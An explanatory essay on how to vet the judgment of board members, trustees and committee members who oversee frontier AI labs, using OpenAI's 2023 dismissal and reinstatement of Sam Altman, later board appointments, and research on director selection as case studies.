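# How to vet the judgment of people appointed to oversee frontier AI labs

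## What overseers of AI labs do and what it means to test their judgment

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have given small groups of people formal power over their managers. An overseer is a member of such a group, which may be a board, committee, trust or council. Some overseers can dismiss a chief executive. Others can stop a model's release or choose the directors who hold these powers.

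Vetting an overseer means finding out, before the appointment, whether the person is likely to do the job well. Some of this is routine, such as looking up a candidate's shareholdings, past employers and publications. Judgment, the ability to reach sound decisions from incomplete evidence, is much harder to check.

### Boards, committees, nonprofits and trusts

A corporation's board of directors chooses the chief executive and watches how that person runs the company, while the executives hire and manage everyone else. Stockholders elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them. When Anthropic introduced its own variation on this arrangement in 2023, it observed that these powers all push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Boards also include independent directors, who are not part of management and have no interest that could compromise their decisions.

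Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, which are small groups of their own members. Anthropic's board, for instance, has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

A nonprofit has a board too, but no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in May 2026 that a nonprofit's directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He was testifying as a paid expert for Elon Musk's side in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that directors oversee the officers but do not manage the organisation themselves, and that they may dismiss the chief executive if they conclude that he or she is not advancing the mission.

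At OpenAI, a nonprofit of this kind controls a business. The OpenAI Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group, the company that raises capital and sells the products, and replace any of them at any time. Its stake in the company was only 26% when OpenAI completed its latest restructuring in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety practices across both organisations, is a committee of the Foundation's board.

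OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company that Delaware has allowed since 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's founding certificate. Only stockholders, not the people meant to benefit, can sue to enforce this balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

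Anthropic added a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people; in a purpose trust, they hold it to advance a stated aim. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that carries no economic rights but lets them elect and remove directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a public share offering, these directors are a majority of the board. The trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). But their main power is over who sits on the board, so a trustee has to be good at judging whether other people will be good judges of models and managers.

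### The decisions

The best-known decision by an AI overseer is the OpenAI board's removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. OpenAI took him back within days. When directors consider dismissing a chief executive, they have to weigh evidence about the person they depend on for much of their information.

Delaying a release calls for judgment. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured a commitment from OpenAI that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could halt a model "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". A threshold is a rule that a test result either meets or doesn't. The commitment matters most when a model has passed but the committee is still uneasy, because members then have only their judgment to go on.

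Restructurings look more like ordinary corporate business, except that the overseers may be negotiating away part of their own organisation's future stake in the company. In 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's board had to decide what share of the company the nonprofit should accept. It took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously. Schizer testified, based on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume, that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly valuing what it got in return.

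### How boards find their members

Boards are responsible for choosing candidates and usually delegate the task to a nominating committee of independent directors. It is harder to see who first suggests the candidates. *Searching for Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2025) uses a US disclosure rule to trace who recommended 5,590 new independent directors at listed companies between 2010 and 2019. Search firms recommended 42% of them, sitting independent directors 29%, and chief executives or other executives 20%. The executives' true share is probably higher, because companies revealed the source for only about 27% of all new independent directors, and the study's checks suggest that this sample over-represents search firms.

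In one study of board appointments, 42% of directors recommended by an independent director already had a direct connection to the board. Among those recommended by a search firm, 26% had one, usually to the chief executive. Directors recommended by the chief executive later received more dissenting votes from shareholders, which Ferri and colleagues interpret as a sign that these directors were friendlier to management. The study is not designed to prove cause and effect, but it gives a reason to ask who recommended an overseer.

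AI labs do not always choose overseers in the usual way. Anthropic's board picked the first LTBT trustees after a year of searching and interviewing, and the trustees now elect their own successors. Because the LTBT controls a majority of board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's control of the board has therefore allowed management a role in choosing directors, even though the trust is meant to be independent of management.

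Nominating committees seem to look mostly for experience. The search firm Spencer Stuart (2026) surveyed 65 chairs of these committees at large and mid-sized US companies. Asked which kind of digital experience mattered most, 73% named AI, up from 33% a year earlier. The labs do mention judgment. When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became an LTBT trustee, Amodei predicted in the announcement by Anthropic (2026) that "his judgment" would make the company better at anticipating AI's economic effects. The evidence Amodei gave was Bernanke's career, which is remarkable, but the announcement doesn't include the argument needed to infer judgment from it.

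### Judgment and the qualities around it

Integrity, freedom from conflicts of interest and a thorough understanding of the technology all help an overseer, but a person with any one of these can still have poor judgment.

The case of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar shows that one of these qualities can change without the others. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, served as an LTBT trustee until August 2026 and then became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, Kahn reports. The move ended his independence from management but did not reduce his legal knowledge, and it is not evidence for or against his honesty or judgment.

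The knowledge an overseer needs also depends on the role. At the Musk trial, OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, and Schizer answered that he did not need to in order to say what a nonprofit board's responsibilities are. That answer is reasonable for that question, but it would not be good enough from a candidate for the SSC.

Delaware law also treats these qualities separately. When a PBC director balances competing interests in a decision, the Delaware Code protects the director if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The first two conditions constrain directors somewhat, but the third barely does. In July 2026 a Delaware court ruled on PBC directors' duties for the first time, in a case where a financing deal could raise two investors' holding from about 25% of a company to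 nearly 85%. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026), the court took the phrase about sound judgment to rule out only corporate waste, which roughly means giving assets away for almost nothing. It dismissed the claims against the directors who had negotiated the deal.

Directors of conventional companies have a similar protection, the business judgment rule. Spencer Stuart's *Becoming an Independent Director* (2026) tells prospective directors that it generally shields them from personal liability if they fulfil their legal duties and act in good faith. This leniency is sensible, because directors who had to pay for every unlucky decision would avoid taking risks. But it also means that courts will rarely correct poor judgment afterwards, so most of the responsibility for preventing it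 falls on whoever appoints the directors.

### Why results are a poor guide

It is hard to test overseers' judgment by how their past decisions turned out, because they make so few major ones. A director can serve for years and vote on dismissing a chief executive once, or never. Boards also decide as groups, so when a vote is unanimous, as the OpenAI board's was on the 2025 restructuring, it doesn't show which directors have better judgment.

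Overseers also often get no feedback on whether their decisions were right. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Nobody can observe what the model would have done in public, so we can't be sure whether the decision prevented serious harm or held back a harmless model.

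Even when a result does arrive, it depends partly on luck. Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to suppose that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was right, whatever the facts of that allegation, because the quality of a decision depends on what the decision-maker knew, or could have found out, at the time. The same distinction applies to the argument over the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyer stressed the outcome, that the nonprofit's stake is now worth about $200 billion, while Schizer objected to how the board had decided.

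In an invented example, delaying a release costs $20 million and removes the risk of a serious incident that would cost $500 million. The delay is worth it if the chance of an incident would otherwise be above 4%, since 4% of $500 million is $20 million.

Suppose an incident would cost a company $500 million and delaying a model's release would cost it $20 million. A careful overseer approves a model with a 2% chance of an incident. This is the right decision because the expected loss is only $10 million, but one time in fifty it leads to a $500 million loss. A careless overseer approves a model with a 10% chance of an incident. The expected loss is $50 million, so the approval is a mistake, but nine times in ten nothing happens and the company appears to have saved $20 million.

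If each of them approves three such models, with independent risks, the careful overseer has a 94% chance of a clean record (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98) and the careless one has a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Three major releases could take up most of an overseer's term. Yet someone who starts out 50% confident that a candidate is like the careful overseer, and then learns of three approvals without an incident, should become only about 56% confident.

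### Predictive validity and range restriction

Researchers who study hiring have a standard way of checking whether an interview or test works. They score candidates at selection, later measure how well the same people perform in the job, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of numbers. This correlation is the method's predictive validity. It is 0 if the selection scores have no relation to later performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly.

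Values in between are easier to understand as probabilities. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve and the validity is 0.5, a candidate who scores in the top half has about a 67% chance of performing in the top half. At a validity of 0.3, the chance is about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A method can therefore be well worth using and still misjudge many candidates.

Calculating how well a test of judgment predicts how people will do the job requires many appointees and a trustworthy measure of their performance. Each AI lab has only a handful of overseers, and the outcomes of their decisions are a poor measure of how good those decisions were. The evidence therefore has to come from other occupations, and part of the work is deciding how much of it applies to AI lab overseers.

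Range restriction is a further difficulty. Employers can observe the performance only of people they appointed, and those people tend to have similar, high scores. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.5 across all applicants and a company appoints only the top tenth of scorers. Among the appointees, the correlation between score and performance falls to about 0.23. The test is as good as before, but the correlation is lower because selection has removed most of the variation in scores.

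Research on directors has a similar limitation. Ferri and colleagues could compare only the "winners" of each search because companies do not disclose the other candidates, and they note that this probably understates the differences between the candidates each source puts forward. A test that would have helped a great deal in choosing directors could therefore show only a weak correlation with performance among those already serving. A useless test could show the same weak correlation, so range restriction can also be used to excuse a bad test. Telling the two apart requires knowing how widely scores varied among all the applicants.

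## How OpenAI's board was chosen before it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023

At the start of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had nine directors. By the summer it had six, four of whom dismissed Sam Altman in November. Five days later they agreed to take him back. Many of the people involved testified in the lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, so outsiders can examine the decision in unusual detail.

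Much of the testimony remains in dispute. In May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported. The jury did not rule on the merits of the complaint (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors. Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to California Insider.

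### Founders, a donor and their associates

On the day after the dismissal, Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, pieced together the board's history from tax filings and archived web pages. Even the membership was hard to establish. On a single day in March 2019, OpenAI published a blog post that listed Shivon Zilis as a director and a new homepage that listed Sue Yoon instead. These nine people held the seats at the start of 2023:

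| Director | Joined | Background | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 2015 | Co-founder and chief executive | November 2023 |
| Greg Brockman | By end of 2017 | Co-founder and president | November 2023 |
| Ilya Sutskever | By end of 2017 | Co-founder and chief scientist | November 2023 |
| Reid Hoffman | March 2018 | Founder of LinkedIn, early investor in OpenAI | January 2023 |
| Adam D'Angelo | April 2018 | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | Stayed |
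| Tasha McCauley | November 2018 | Technology entrepreneur | November 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | 2019 or 2020 | Technology investor, adviser to OpenAI | March 2023 |
| Will Hurd | May 2021 | Former congressman and CIA officer | July 2023 |
| Helen Toner | September 2021 | Researcher at Georgetown University | November 2023 |

Six of the nine had founded, funded or advised OpenAI, or had worked for one of its donors, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its founder, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board at the same time and left in late 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined around when he left, and Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her. That is plausible, but a reader of Loeber's essay replied that Open Philanthropy's right to a seat had lasted only three years. If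 so, Karnofsky could have suggested Toner but had no power to insist on her.

Founding or funding an organisation shows commitment to it, but is weak evidence of how someone would deal with a chief executive they had stopped trusting. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) includes a message from October 2022 in which Altman called Hoffman, one of the directors, "generally a good board member". The merits he listed were unrelated to oversight: Hoffman had backed OpenAI when nobody else would and had helped it deal with Microsoft, its largest investor.

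### Three departures and a deadlock

Hoffman, who had co-founded a rival AI lab, left in January 2023 to avoid conflicts with his investments. Zilis left in March, and Hurd left in July to run for president. OpenAI replaced none of them. The remaining board had three directors who worked at OpenAI (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three who did not (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner).

OpenAI tried to recruit new board members. According to Heath, who read the unsealed evidence, it considered four AI safety experts: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. None joined before the dismissal. Toner agreed in her deposition that Altman had been dragging his feet, and said he had contributed to the board's "significantly being deadlocked". She recalled that the candidates he proposed generally had "more of a commercial startup background".

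This is only Toner's account. ChatGPT had turned a research organisation into a large consumer business within months, and Altman could reasonably have thought that its board needed commercial experience. Christiano eventually joined the board in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

The directors did some vetting. D'Angelo interviewed Bret Taylor, a technology executive whom Altman had proposed. McCauley, who cautioned that her memory was imperfect, recalled that Taylor had raised a concern about his own conflicts because of his long acquaintance with Altman and many connections to him. The interview produced useful information about Taylor's independence only because he volunteered it. Taylor became the board's chair after the crisis.

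Meanwhile, the directors disagreed about whether one of them should stay. In April 2023, Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo should leave because his conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo's company ran Poe, which gave people access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner testified that the board had already agreed that directors could not be closely involved with a company training its own competing models. Poe did not train any. Brockman then gave a different reason, that having a customer on the board was causing confusion inside the company. Toner concluded that the two men were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. Loeber, who had no stake in the dispute, thought D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe.

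Toner also testified that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board. Altman dropped the idea after D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner objected. They were right to object, because a director who has just accepted that much money from the chief executive cannot credibly supervise him.

In October 2023, Toner risked losing her board seat after she published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member and that he had at one point supported removing her. McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave.

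The board had three employees and three outsiders, so any change could decide who controlled it. Adding an AI safety expert who sided with the outsiders would have given them a four-to-three majority, while removing Toner would have given the employees a three-to-two majority. Both groups therefore had a reason to assess candidates more by how they would vote than by whether their judgment was good.

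### What the directors knew

The directors acted on what Toner called "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single event, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley told the court that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice reported.

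The directors had some of the evidence first-hand. Robertson, Lopatto and Field report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that nobody told the directors in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. Zilis, who left the board before the dismissal and sent Altman a supportive message after it, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned about this. McCauley also knew first-hand what she had and had not said about Toner.

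Guests at a dinner asked D'Angelo how OpenAI's startup fund worked, and he emailed the board to find out. The replies showed that Altman owned the fund, although he was supposedly an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons, according to the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey.

In Hagey's account, which the blogger Zvi summarised in *OpenAI #12*, Altman said that OpenAI's internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner, one of OpenAI's directors, checked and found that the group, which reviewed models before release, had approved only one.

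The rest of the evidence came largely from two executives, Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati. Sutskever had been discussing Altman with the three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

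### What they did not check or foresee

Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever admitted that he had not verified several of his claims. The memo alleged that Altman's previous employer, the startup investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also relied on Murati when he wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and he did not ask Brockman. He accused Altman of lying about what Jason Kwon, a lawyer at OpenAI, thought of a safety review for the model GPT-4 Turbo, but he had not spoken to Kwon. Asked why he had not contacted the people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

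These are serious failures, but they are mainly Sutskever's. He did not know whether the other directors had followed his suggestions about whom to interview, and he could not recall discussing it. The outsiders also had evidence besides his memo. Murati had spoken to them herself, and ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup* reported that Toner said in 2024 that two executives had brought the board evidence. Peters's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* reported that Murati later repeated one of the most important allegations under oath, testifying that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had exempted a new model from safety review.

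Secrecy explains some of the missing checks. Toner has said the directors expected Altman to fight them hard if he learned what they were considering, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. But the secrecy left them with evidence they could not easily use in public. In Hagey's account, they kept quiet about their reasons largely to protect Murati as a source. When they announced the dismissal, they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

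The directors also misjudged how people would react. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". The directors made Murati interim chief executive and were counting on her support, yet Hagey reports that they did not tell her why they had fired Altman. During the weeks they spent discussing the decision, they could have prepared a statement, a successor and a plan for the staff without revealing it.

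When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about the process of removing Altman, he said that it was "rushed", and that this was "because the board was inexperienced" in "board matters". His testimony is valuable because he was one of the four people who made the decision, but he had reasons to be kind to the company. He still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. He was also describing himself, since he had sat on the board for about six years. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so he himself had time to think about what would follow.

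### The reversal

D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed the document dismissing Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field). They announced the dismissal the next day and also removed Brockman from the board.

The directors spent the weekend negotiating with Altman and others. Sutskever testified that the board held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The merger talks ended almost immediately. He remembered Toner as the director most supportive of the merger. Toner disputes this, writing in a post that the Marketing AI Institute quoted that she "wasn't the one who made" the call happen and that she disagreed with his recollection of the other directors' views.

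Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which they said would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her answer was defensible in principle, given the directors' duty to that mission, but it was a mistake to say it to executives who were deciding whether to stay.

In the early hours of Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" for removing him. They may not have explained themselves to her earlier, and this explanation did not persuade her. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in four days.

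More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire all of them to work under Altman. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he had thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, firmly supported Altman, and Murati asked him for a public statement of support. Toner said that a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic on her, according to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members*.

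Altman returned as chief executive under a new board, which hired a law firm to review the dismissal. D'Angelo was the only outside director to keep his seat. Fortune (2023), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Altman had asked for a seat but the negotiators refused.

### Whether OpenAI chose the wrong people

Loeber criticised the directors' inexperience and lack of preparation, and also questioned the independence of McCauley and Toner. Both sat on the small advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that received most of its money from Open Philanthropy. He thought that two directors with such similar affiliations would tend to vote together.

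Yet the same directors objected to the payment to Hurd, discovered who owned the startup fund and caught a false claim about safety approvals. Zvi argues that any responsible board would have removed Altman if Hagey's facts are right. Whether they are right is far from settled, since Altman disputes the accusations of dishonesty and the jury did not decide the matter. But Murati, who had wanted him back, testified that he had been "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

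The directors seem to have been better at deciding whether to trust Altman than at predicting what would happen if they removed him. These are separate skills, and nothing known about how the directors joined the board suggests that anyone tested them for either. A person can get a seat as a founder or donor without having these skills, and an interview about conflicts of interest would not reveal whether a candidate had them.

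### Whether the vacancies caused the crisis

The three departures made the dismissal easier. Sutskever testified that removing Altman had not been feasible earlier, and that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

If the dismissal needed a simple majority of the sitting directors, the four who signed would have been one vote short on a board of nine, but they had enough on a board of six. Loeber suggests that the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departing directors had stayed. The vote count alone makes this doubtful, because four is also a majority of seven, so two would have had to stay to block it. But one friendly director could still have warned Altman or talked Sutskever out of supporting the dismissal.

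Zvi blames Altman for letting three allies leave without making sure that others replaced them. This was a mistake from Altman's point of view, but avoiding it might not have improved oversight. Prompt replacements might also have been allies, leaving the outsiders unable to act on what they discovered.

A board of nine that dismissed Altman would have faced the same opposition from employees and the same offer from Microsoft, so the vacancies also do not explain why the dismissal failed.

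### Whether any directors could have won

In a 2024 essay in *The Economist*, McCauley and Toner argued that a company's self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives, and that governments therefore need to regulate AI. If they are right, choosing better overseers will not help much, because the people with money at stake can overrule them.

Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, published a rebuttal. As Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reported, they cited the law firm's review, which rejected the idea that AI safety concerns had made it necessary to replace Altman. That finding is relevant to whether the dismissal was justified, but it does not answer the argument about incentives, which would apply even if the directors had been wrong about Altman.

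While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire OpenAI's staff, Lightcap estimated that paying them for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which he said included vetting a new board with Nadella's approval. An investor with that much influence over who becomes an overseer also has considerable power over what the overseers will later be willing to do.

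But Toner's testimony suggests that the result was not inevitable. She complained that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati could have changed the outcome, the directors might have won by securing her support beforehand. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". The directors had also done little to offer an alternative to employees, who, according to Toner, believed that the only options were Altman's return or the company's destruction.

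The directors would have needed more than good character to prevail against Microsoft and most of the staff, and perhaps no preparation would have been enough. Still, they kept some bargaining power even when almost everyone at the company was threatening to leave. They got D'Angelo onto the new board and kept Altman off it.

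## The directors OpenAI recruited after the crisis

Two newcomers joined Adam D'Angelo on the board that took over when Sam Altman returned. Bret Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Larry Summers, an economist, had been US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard University. Fortune reported at the time that they had to help choose a larger board. They also had to supervise an investigation of Altman's dismissal. By September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's board had 11 members, most of whom had run large organisations.

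### Choosing a board by text message

On 21 November 2023, while still negotiating his return, Altman texted Microsoft's leaders to ask for their views on possible directors. The messages became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit, and GeekWire reported many of the names when Satya Nadella testified in 2026.

Microsoft had no formal role in governing OpenAI, but its executives discussed more than a dozen possible directors. Their comments were mostly about temperament. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the former television executive Anne Sweeney "solid, thoughtful, calm". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, described Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb, as "great". Such impressions can be based on years of acquaintance, but in the remarks GeekWire quoted, the executives didn't mention any decision that a candidate had got right or wrong.

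The executives had clearer reasons for turning people down. Scott gave Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Those ties could have been a problem for OpenAI too, but he was describing Microsoft's interests.

By the evening, Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith objected that Summers was "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers, given their conversations, and asked whether Microsoft could accept the plan. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night. OpenAI dates its decision to rehire Altman to the same day, so anyone who wanted to look into Smith's objection had only hours.

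Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. Of the 13 other outside candidates whom GeekWire names, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, later joined the board. Smith also failed to keep Summers off it. Altman complained that the arrangement was "bullshit", which suggests that the board was a compromise rather than his choice. Even so, he had discussed the position with a man who would soon be investigating him, and then asked OpenAI's largest investor to agree to the appointment.

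### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, and Taylor and Summers supervised the firm's work. The directors who had dismissed Altman had demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving, according to the journalist Ronan Farrow in the April 2026 interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*.

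The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024. It examined concerns that people had brought to the old board and other issues that the firm found. It concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. It also found that the old directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that they had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

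OpenAI published no finding on the most important question, whether Altman had been honest with his directors. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement, which accused him of not being consistently candid, accurately gave the directors' reasons. This means the directors believed the accusation, but it doesn't establish that the accusation was true. Fortune (2024) pointed out that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust. The conclusion about removal is also weaker than it sounds, because a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to.

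Two years later, Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated Altman for the *New Yorker*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised their article, which drew on memos by former colleagues who accused him of repeated deception. They also reported that WilmerHale never wrote a report and gave its findings in oral briefings. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the briefings, but a person with direct knowledge told the reporters this was "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said that doubts about the review might require another investigation.

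Farrow contrasted this with WilmerHale's investigations of the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports hundreds of pages long. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, called the OpenAI investigation "mostly fake" and thought it had looked for possible crimes instead of examining Altman's past conduct more broadly. One person the firm interviewed told the *Washington Post* that it had offered no confidential way to share information, which could have discouraged employees from criticising a chief executive who was back in charge.

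OpenAI says the committee gave WilmerHale the authority and resources for a comprehensive review, and that the firm briefed the committee several times. The critics could still be right, since a firm can read 30,000 documents to answer a narrow question. OpenAI could also have had an ordinary legal reason to avoid a written report, because opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain one.

Everyone who joined the board later has to supervise Altman without a written account of the most detailed inquiry into whether his directors could trust him. The lack of a report also makes Taylor and Summers harder to assess. Their first major decision was to recommend that the board keep Altman, and it is very difficult to tell whether they decided well without a record of what they knew.

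The review also served as a background check on a board candidate, since Altman regained his seat the day OpenAI announced the result. No other OpenAI director is known to have faced a comparable review before joining.

### Nine appointments and the reasons for them

OpenAI appointed nine directors from business, government and finance between November 2023 and July 2026. The last column of the table classifies each director's experience.

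| Director | Joined | Background | Main qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Co-chief executive of Salesforce; runs the AI startup Sierra | Executive experience |
| Larry Summers | November 2023 | US Treasury secretary, president of Harvard | Government service, financial skill |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Executive experience |
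| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | General counsel of Sony, president of Sony Entertainment | Legal skill, executive experience |
| Fidji Simo | March 2024 | Chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart | Executive experience |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Army general who led the National Security Agency | Government service |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Founder of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners | Financial skill, executive experience |
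| David Vélez | July 2026 | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | Executive experience, financial skill |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Executive experience, financial skill |

OpenAI's only stated reason for appointing Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo was that they had led global organisations and dealt with complex regulation. Summers's appeal was his ties to Wall Street and Washington, according to Metz (2025) in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*.

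According to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Nakasone's security background suits the Foundation's work on preparing society for AI's risks. The profile also describes Ogunlesi as the board's finance expert. His expertise is useful to a charity whose endowment is one very large holding that it cannot easily sell.

When Vélez and Vince joined, the OpenAI Foundation cited their leadership of global institutions and their use of technology to widen access to financial services. Taylor added that their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses and people. Their banking experience was also of practical use because OpenAI had filed confidentially for a public share offering the month before.

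OpenAI did not present any of the five people it announced in March 2024 and July 2026 as an expert on AI models or their dangers, although Taylor runs an AI company and several of the others have led technology businesses. It separately recruited two researchers with that expertise, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano.

OpenAI has also said very little about how it assessed anyone. In its announcements of March 2024 and July 2026, it described the candidates' careers and praised them, but did not say who had suggested or interviewed them or whom else the board had considered. The private process may have been rigorous. D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor before the crisis, for instance, which the public knows only because of the lawsuit.

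### What a check on Summers could have found

In November 2025, US lawmakers released correspondence between Summers and Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and sex offender. Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" of staying in contact with Epstein and withdrew from public commitments. He resigned from OpenAI's board two days later.

The emails came from Epstein's estate, so nobody vetting Summers in 2023 could have read them. But a news search would have found the association, because in May 2023, six months before Summers joined the board, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported on meetings between the two men. The people choosing the board could then have asked Summers how long the contact had continued and whether any of the correspondence would embarrass OpenAI, though he might not have answered fully.

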